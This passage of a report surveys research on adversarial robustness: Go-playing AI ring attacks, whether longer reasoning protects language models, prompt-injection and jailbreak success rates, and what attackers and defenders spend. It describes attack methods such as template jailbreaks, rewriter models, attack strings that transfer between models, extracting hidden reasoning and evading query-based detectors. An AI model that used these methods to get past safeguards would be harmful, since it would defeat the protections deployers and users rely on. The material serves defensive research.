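KataGo's search doesn't have this problem because it examines thousands of terrible moves on a simulated board, and only the move it plays has any effect. Reasoning gives the same protection only while its steps stay private and affect nothing else.

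#### Tools and hidden reasoning

Many newer models use tools while they reason, for example to search the web or run a program. A harmful tool call takes effect immediately, regardless of the final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools inside their reasoning. As the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the robustness of Phi-4-reasoning against harmful calls fell from 100% to about 87%, which is about 1.7 slips per 100,000 tokens in the simple formula. This evidence is only preliminary because the models had no real tools.

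Developers can hide the reasoning from users, as OpenAI does, but this doesn't always work. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which people tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their hidden reasoning. Both models revealed it at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### Does reasoning help only when the input is familiar?

In OpenAI's tests, longer reasoning cut the success rate of some text attacks almost to zero, but it hardly helped against Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs with small changes that cause models to misidentify them. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that these images fooled the vision version of o1 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown.

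McDonald and colleagues propose an explanation, the *Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis* (RICH), which holds that extra computation helps more when the parts of the attacked input are closer to the model's training data. A model can apply a familiar instruction to a new combination of familiar parts, but if the attack makes the parts themselves unrecognisable, the model has nothing reliable to reason about.

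In one example, models were given an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, to describe. A model without adversarial training described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to name the subject from that description, it chose "seashore" with both short and long reasoning. The most robust model described a black bird that might be a duck, and from that description Claude reached the right answer, but only with long reasoning.

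#### Three models with different training

The main experiments compared three related models. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 had light adversarial training, only in the part that processes images. Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 had trained on altered images both when it first learned to connect images with text and when it learned to follow instructions.

The team asked each model for the shape of an object in a picture. An attacker with access to the model's weights adjusted the picture step by step until the model gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. Some prompts also stated the correct shape and told the model to trust the text over the picture. The team repeated the correct description up to five times as a crude way to make the model use more computation. The table gives the average number of steps the attacker needed when allowed to make large changes to the picture.

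| Model | No protective text | Description given once | Description given five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The most robust model gained by far the most, as the hypothesis predicts. However, most of its gain came from including the text, not from repeating it. Repetition added 12.4 steps, and the standard errors of the two averages are between 8 and 10 steps. Repetition is also an odd substitute for reasoning, since it may work by giving the text more weight. This experiment is therefore better evidence that robust models can use a protective instruction than that they benefit from thinking longer.

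When the attacker could make only smaller changes, the lightly trained FARE model gained more steps from the repeated text, going from 18.8 to 27.2. McDonald and colleagues take this as further support, because smaller changes keep the picture closer to the training data. But the proportional gain was 45%, compared with 37% with the larger changes, so the support is weak.

#### Reasoning about altered photographs

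The team then returned to Attack-Bard and compared direct answers with answers that followed a written description of up to 500 tokens. The last two models in the table are much larger and had to choose from 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their scores cannot be compared with the others.

| Model | Original images, without and with reasoning | Altered images, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
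| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |

A comparison between models gives stronger evidence for the hypothesis. Reasoning removed 41% of LLaVA's errors on the original images but only 10% of its errors on the altered ones. The two models with adversarial training benefited about equally on both sets. The two largest models gained little on the altered images, so size did not substitute for adversarial training.

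The last experiment used InternVL 3.5, a model with 20 billion weights that had learned to reason at length. Letting it reason for up to thousands of tokens made it only slightly more robust. After the team adversarially trained the part that processes images, the same amount of reasoning made the model significantly more robust. The language part was the same in both versions, so the difference must come from what the model extracted from the image.

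More robust training did not always increase the gain from reasoning. Some versions of InternVL had been trained to be more robust at some loss of accuracy on normal images, and longer reasoning helped these less. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible improvement.

#### What this means for unfamiliar situations

If the hypothesis is right, longer reasoning can help a model combine familiar things in a new way, but it will help least with inputs that the model misreads from the start, which is where people would most like to rely on it. Attackers can look for such inputs. The defender then has to train the model on similar inputs before the extra computation helps, which again requires guessing what attackers will do.

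The Go results only partly fit this hypothesis. Adversarial training made search more useful against the original ring attack, but not much more so against new attacks. That fits the hypothesis if the new attacks led to positions unlike those in training.

It is hard to say whether they did, because the hypothesis does not define the parts of an input or how to measure their distance from the training data. Every stone and nearly every small shape in a ring attack is common in KataGo's training data, and only the whole ring is rare. Search should have helped a lot if the parts are small shapes, but not if the whole ring counts as one part. For images, the size of the change gives a rough measure of distance, but Go positions and text have no obvious equivalent.

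### Tests on later models

In the first large test on agents (models that act through tools), a public competition in 2025, people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results and calls its evidence on reasoning inconclusive. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust, and longer reasoning barely helped o3-mini.

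The most direct test on a recent model is from September 2026. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write prompt injections and used it to attack GPT-5.6-Terra, one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on 560 agent tests.

| Reasoning effort | Success per attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
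| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

Longer reasoning helped only slightly. Going from low to high effort lowered the attacker's success per attempt by about 21 points on the Elo scale used earlier for Go. KataGo gained more than that from a single doubling of its search against the most persistent ring attacks. The comparison is rough because Yin and colleagues do not give the number of reasoning tokens at each setting. They also did not retrain the attacker for each setting, and an attacker trained against high effort might have done better.

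This does not contradict OpenAI's results on maths, because the two tests differ in almost every respect. Terra's low setting may already include enough reasoning to stop the easier attacks. The attacker had also learned from many attempts on Terra, which makes this test more like the Go tests. With a trained attacker and a realistic task, the attack success rate did not fall towards zero as it had on maths.

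The ten-attempt figures also show that the formula for independent risks can overestimate an attacker's success. At 18.3% per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 87% of the time. The measured figure was only 45.0%, because the attacker succeeded repeatedly on some tests and never on others.

#### Results in both directions

Other tests found that reasoning can make a model less safe. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that switching on reasoning in Qwen-Flash made injected instructions succeed more often in nearly every setting, apparently because the model became better at carrying them out. Zaremba and colleagues similarly saw attack success rise at first, when o1 had just enough reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. Fortune (2025) describes a study of an attack on the reasoning process, in which the success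 rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to at least 80% with very long reasoning. More computation evidently doesn't protect a model when the attacker influences how the model uses it.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tried to talk nine leading reasoning models out of their answers over several turns of conversation. Most resisted significantly better than ordinary models, though misleading suggestions worked on all nine. The study compared different models, so differences in training may explain part of the advantage.

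The same study found that long reasoning had made models overconfident. As a result, a defence that relies on a model's confidence in its answer failed on them, although it works for ordinary language models. In Go, KataGo's confidence was just as misleading during ring attacks.

The form of the reasoning may matter as well as its length. Some newer models save computation with latent reasoning, which uses a few vectors of numbers instead of written text. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on six benchmarks and found that latent reasoning was generally less robust than written reasoning, especially when the attacker could see the weights.

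#### Reasoning compared with other differences

The task can matter far more than the effort setting. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning but no additional safeguards, 17.8% of single attacks succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extended reasoning did not make the model safe there, although these figures do not show how the model would have done without it.

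Models also differ widely in how well they resist attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that on one prompt-injection benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 30.4% against GPT-5.6-Terra, a fifteenfold difference. By comparison, raising Terra's reasoning from low to high in the test by Yin and colleagues cut the ten-attempt success rate by only a tenth.

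## 2024 to 2026: What attackers and defenders pay

Success rates like these depend on how hard the attacker tries. A model that resists 15 attempts may fail on the thousandth, and an attacker who trains against the model usually does better than one who copies a published prompt. It is therefore useful to know how much effort an attack takes and how much work a defender must do to increase it.

### Why the attacker has the advantage

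Training a robust policy means solving a problem of the form

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{a}\, L(\theta, a)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $a$ for an attack and $L$ for the damage the attack does. The defender chooses $\theta$ first, and it has to hold up against every possible $a$. The attacker then examines the finished system and needs only one $a$ that works.

A released model usually stays the same for a while, so an attacker can also test thousands of ideas on a frozen copy and use only the ones that work. In Go, finding attacks took about 18 times as much computation as training against them, but the defender still did worse.

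### How many examples robustness takes

An early theoretical result suggested that a defender might also need far more training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. In their simplest model, each example is a list of $d$ numbers with a label $y$ of +1 or −1:

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g$$

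Here $\theta^*$ is the centre of the positive class, $g$ is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets how noisy the examples are. The attacker may change each number in an example by up to $\varepsilon$.

Suppose that $d$ is 10,000, every entry of $\theta^*$ is 1, and $\sigma$ is 5. The noise is so large that the sign of any single number in an example matches its class only 58% of the time. But a simple classifier that combines all 10,000 numbers is right more than 99.9% of the time. It multiplies one training example by its label to get weights $w = yx$, then classifies a new example by the sign of $\sum_i w_i x_i$.

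Each weight learned from one example is 1 plus a random error, typically about 5 in size. These errors mostly cancel out on ordinary new examples. But an attacker who knows the weights can shift each number by 0.5, a tenth of the noise, in the direction that lowers the correct class's score. The errors then add up, and the score falls by $0.5\sum_i |w_i|$. Averaging the weights over more training examples shrinks the errors, so the same attack lowers the score less.

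| Training examples | Average score for the correct class | Amount the attack removes | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9,800 | over 99.9% | about 57% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

Ten examples are few, but the number needed grows with the input size $d$. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, and prove that one example is then enough for good ordinary accuracy, however large $d$ is. Good accuracy under attack takes a number of examples roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, again up to a constant, no learning method can do much better than guessing under attack. So an input with a hundred times as many numbers needs about ten times as many examples.

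The size of this penalty depends on the data. In another of their models, every input value is either +1 or −1, much as most pixels in a scanned digit are black or white. A classifier can round each altered value back to whichever is nearer, which removes small changes, so it doesn't need extra examples.

Experiments on photographs showed a similar gap. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, until it resisted attacks on nearly all of its training set. It classified only 47% of new images correctly under attack, compared with 87% without an attack.

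Later results made the role of data less clear. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, found that much of the extra data can be unlabelled, which is cheaper to collect. But Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple models more data at first widens the gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and standard classifiers.

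KataGo's developers can generate as many new games as they can pay to compute, but their games contained too few rings of too few kinds. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in language models. After adversarial training, a model may refuse a harmful request that has an optimised string of characters attached, but comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense.

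They explain this by separating two tasks in adversarial training, which must find the worst small change to each training prompt and use prompts that represent what people will actually write. Researchers have worked mostly on finding the worst change, while training on small, fixed sets of prompts.

To get more varied prompts, Hu and colleagues used a language model that can work backwards from a harmful answer to requests that might have produced it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and trained on the 16 that worked best for each, 1,600 prompts in all. They report considerably better robustness than with fixed sets of prompts. Their proof guarantees good coverage only to the extent that the generated prompts match real ones, so the defender still has to anticipate what attackers will write.

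### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, showed that in some problems even unlimited data cannot make a classifier both robust and as accurate as possible. In their example, one feature of the input matches the correct label 95% of the time. Many other features are only weakly related to the label, but their average identifies it more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on the average. An attacker who shifts every weak feature slightly can make the average indicate the wrong label, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to below 1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

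No classifier can do very well on both measures. Take an attacked example whose strong feature is correct. Its weak features now point to the wrong class, so it looks just like an unattacked example from that class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. A classifier must give both the same answer, and that answer is wrong for one of them. Unattacked examples of this kind make up 5% of the ordinary data, and attacked ones make up 95% of the data under attack. Each percentage point of ordinary accuracy that the classifier gives up can therefore gain at most 95/5 = 19 points under attack:

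$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le 19 \times (1 - \text{ordinary accuracy})$$

The limit is 19% at 99% ordinary accuracy and 76% at 96%. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) similarly attributes the trade-off to accurate models relying on correlations that hold in the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

Tseng and colleagues cite this result but argue that Go has no such fundamental trade-off. In the classification example, the weak features are useful until an attacker interferes with them, whereas Go always involves an opponent. A ring that can be captured is in danger even if the current opponent doesn't know how to capture it, and a program that judged it correctly would play better against everyone. The strength that KataGo lost in the nine-round defence is therefore not a loss inherent to Go.

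Classifiers do not always show this trade-off either. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on handwritten digits when training data were scarce. In the language-model experiments described next, ordinary accuracy usually stayed the same or improved.

### Larger models and larger budgets

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how the computation needed for attack and defence changes as models grow. Two of the team, Tom Tseng and Adam Gleave, had also worked on the Go attacks. The researchers turned language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, because a classifier's mistakes are easy to identify. The attacks added a short string to the text, and more computation let them search longer for a better string.

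Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded against the smallest model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one about a fiftieth its size, and on a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference.

Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, the team attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of the pool and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total, because each round took much more.

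The team then asked how much an attacker would have to spend to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trained for longer. If $D$ is the computation spent on adversarial training and $A$ is the computation spent on the attack, their results roughly follow

$$A \propto D^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

for every model size they studied. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only ten times as much.

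The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more compute than defending it. This extrapolation assumes that the attacker keeps using the method the defender trained against. Large models kept most of their protection when the team inserted the string near the end of the text instead of at the very end, but no model reliably did when the string was at the beginning.

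The exponent $s$ compares how fast the attacker's and defender's computation grow, not how much each uses in total. On the spam task, an attack on a single email succeeded half the time using a millionth of the computation spent on the model's original training. Adversarial training that used about ten times as much computation as that one attack cut its success rate to below 10%. The defender trains once to protect the model on every email, while this attacker has to search again for each new one. The Go attackers were better off, because a trained adversary could beat the same victim in game after game with little extra computation.

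### Measuring attacks by their computation

In older branches of computer security, engineers rate a system by its *work factor*, the effort needed to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. It points out that a test allowing ten attempts gives the same 100% score to a model that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and one that complies on the tenth.

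The team measures effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Running a model with $N$ weights on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations, so a model with 7 billion weights uses about 4 trillion to process 300 tokens. After each step of an attack, the team records the average computation used so far and the share of harmful requests that have succeeded. Plotting that share against computation gives a *risk-compute curve*. They summarise the curve by the computation needed to succeed on half the requests and the average rise in the success rate per unit of computation.

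The team compared three kinds of attack on 200 harmful requests. A search uses the model's weights to find a string of tokens that makes the model comply. A rewriter is another language model that revises the request after each refusal. Templates are ready-made ways to disguise a request. The table gives the computation, in trillions of operations, needed to reach 50% success, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

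| Model | Search | Rewriter | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| The same Qwen3 model with extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

The search needed 20 times as much computation against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smaller one, but templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Even the twentyfold increase overstates the larger model's robustness. Most of it arises because the model has about 15 times as many weights, and the computation per search step grows roughly in proportion. An attacker would choose the templates, which produced about 18 times as much risk per unit of computation against this model.

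Extra safety training made the Qwen3 model harder to attack with the rewriter but easier to attack with the search. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this happened because the training used attacks written in natural language, while the search produces strings that look nothing like it. Protection also varied by kind of harm. With templates, reaching 50% success took about five times as much computation for the best protected kind as for the worst.

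Later training can also undo earlier protection. The team tested Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Templates succeeded 50% of the time after the stage that trained the model to imitate good answers, 67% after training on people's preferences, and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. A developer who tested only the first of these versions would have badly overestimated the safety of the finished model.

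Attackers can also save money by searching for attack strings on a cheaper model. Strings found on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, and further searching hardly raised that rate.

As in Go, these costs are upper bounds on what a capable attacker would need. The attacks had at most ten steps, and the team did not adapt them to any particular defence. Another language model, which could make mistakes, judged whether each attack had succeeded.

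### Trying again

Even a very safe model may fail if an attacker can try many times, because the small risks add up. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, after 1,000 attempts and about 95% after 3,000.

This calculation applies to one prompt, repeated. Across many prompts, the average behaves differently, because some requests have a much better chance than others, as in the ten-attempt tests on GPT-5.6-Terra. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, let $P$ be the chance that the model answers a randomly chosen prompt safely. The average chance that all $k$ attempts fail is then

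$$1 - \Pi_k = \mathbb{E}[P^k]$$

where $\Pi_k$ is the attack success rate after $k$ attempts. Early attempts succeed on the easy prompts, so the hard ones make up more and more of what remains.

The attacker's failure rate falls more slowly with repeated attempts when more prompts have a near-zero chance of success. Suppose the share of prompts with a success chance below $q$ is $\sqrt{q}$, so that 1% of prompts have a chance below one in 10,000. The average failure rate after $k$ attempts is then roughly $0.89/\sqrt{k}$, and the attacker has to make four times as many attempts to halve it. The failure rate falls much faster if every prompt has at least a 10% chance of success on each attempt. At most $0.9^k$ of the attacks then still fail after $k$ attempts, which is 35% after ten and 0.5% after fifty.

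| Attempts | One prompt, 0.1% chance each time: still failing | Many prompts, $\sqrt{q}$ rule: still failing | Every prompt at least 10%: still failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | about 27% | at most 35% |
| 100 | 90.5% | about 9% | at most 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | about 3% | practically none |

Halder and colleagues observed both patterns. Repeated sampling without an added attack string produced the slow decline. A strong attack on smaller open models, such as one with 3 billion weights, produced the fast decline because it left hardly any request safe. A stronger OpenAI model stayed close to the slow pattern under attack. The team reused the same strings across many requests, so attacks tailored to each model could succeed more often. They also did not test additional defences, and filters could make attacks succeed less often.

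A defender therefore can't predict a persistent attacker's success from the average success rate per attempt alone. Fixing weak prompts helps a lot when a few of them cause most failures, but when an attack weakens every prompt, limiting the number of attempts delays the attacker only briefly.

### Attacking the network from inside

If finding attacks is the defender's main expense, one remedy is to find them more cheaply. *Latent adversarial training* skips the search for an input and directly alters the network's activations. Split the network into an early part $f$, which turns an input $x$ into activations, and a later part $g$, which turns these into an answer. Ordinary adversarial training looks for a change $\delta$ to the input:

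$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i+\delta_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

Latent adversarial training applies the change after the early part:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The sum runs over the training examples, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $L$ measures the error. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that later layers represent an input by its more general features. A single change to that representation could correspond to many inputs, including ones nobody has thought of.

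They compared the two methods on attacks not used in training. Because making a model more robust can reduce its ordinary accuracy, they measured the whole range of trade-offs between the two for each method. On photographs, latent training improved this measure 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, across 18 kinds of attack. On classifying text that describes injuries, its advantage was only about 1%.

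Most of the image networks that Casper and colleagues trained on small pixel changes became more vulnerable to the attacks they hadn't been trained on. In some settings, both methods also made a language model more likely to respond to a *trojan*, a hidden trigger that the team had planted in it.

Adversarial training on a language model's internal numbers is attractive mainly because it is faster than training on text attacks. Text changes one token at a time, so finding a good attack takes a long search, whereas a computer can adjust the internal numbers smoothly. Many researchers therefore alter the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the model's first layer. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on altered embeddings also protects against attacks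 made of real tokens.

Despite the saving, training on embedding attacks does not always protect a model better than training on text attacks. *SecPO* (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model to resist prompt injection, using six versions of embedding attacks. Attacks then succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of text attacks. Training on embedding attacks may also fail to prevent the past-tense and translation failures that Hu and colleagues describe, because a small change to the activations of a familiar prompt may never resemble the same request in another language.

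Tseng and colleagues suggest using latent training to speed up the search for attacks in Go, but nobody appears to have tried it there. One difficulty is that a change to KataGo's activations may not correspond to any position that can arise on the board. The method would help only if training the network to resist these artificial changes also helped it evaluate real rings of stones.

### Defences that respond to the attacker

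Defenders can also stop attackers from testing inputs freely. An attacker who cannot see a model's weights often has to send it many slightly different versions of the same input and watch how the answers change. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a record of past queries to detect this pattern. Most defences of this kind compare a short summary of each new query with stored summaries, and reject the query or ban the account if two are too similar.

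*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that stateful defences have cut the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as 0%. One defence made attackers open as many as 65 accounts to copy a single model by querying it. This does not prevent theft, but it makes theft harder without changing the robustness of the model itself.

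The weakness of these defences is the rule for deciding which queries count as similar. Chen, Carlini and Wagner presented a class of attacks designed to avoid detection in the same paper as their defence. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that attackers can also adjust the size and direction of their changes to keep successive queries just far enough apart. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found the defences of the time insecure. A stricter rule catches more attackers but also more ordinary users, because someone who rewords a question several times to get a clearer answer may look much like an attacker. On a service with ten million queries a day, wrongly flagging one harmless query in 10,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms daily.

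Query logs are also useless against an attacker with a private copy of the model. Anyone can download KataGo and train against it without its developers knowing. The strings that transferred between Qwen models show that an attacker can also do some of the work on a different model.

Tseng and colleagues' suggestion to let the victim keep learning during an attack goes further, because all the Go attacks relied on a frozen victim. A Go program can learn to resist a known attack with fairly little training, so an exploit might stop working soon after its first few wins, and the attacker would have to find a new one each time.

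Nobody appears to have published a test of this in Go. The program would have to lose some games first, which may be acceptable in a board game but not where a single failure does serious damage. An attacker might also lose on purpose in particular ways to train the program to play badly. An attacker who could copy the program and its learning procedure could practice the attack privately, resetting the copy after every failed attempt.
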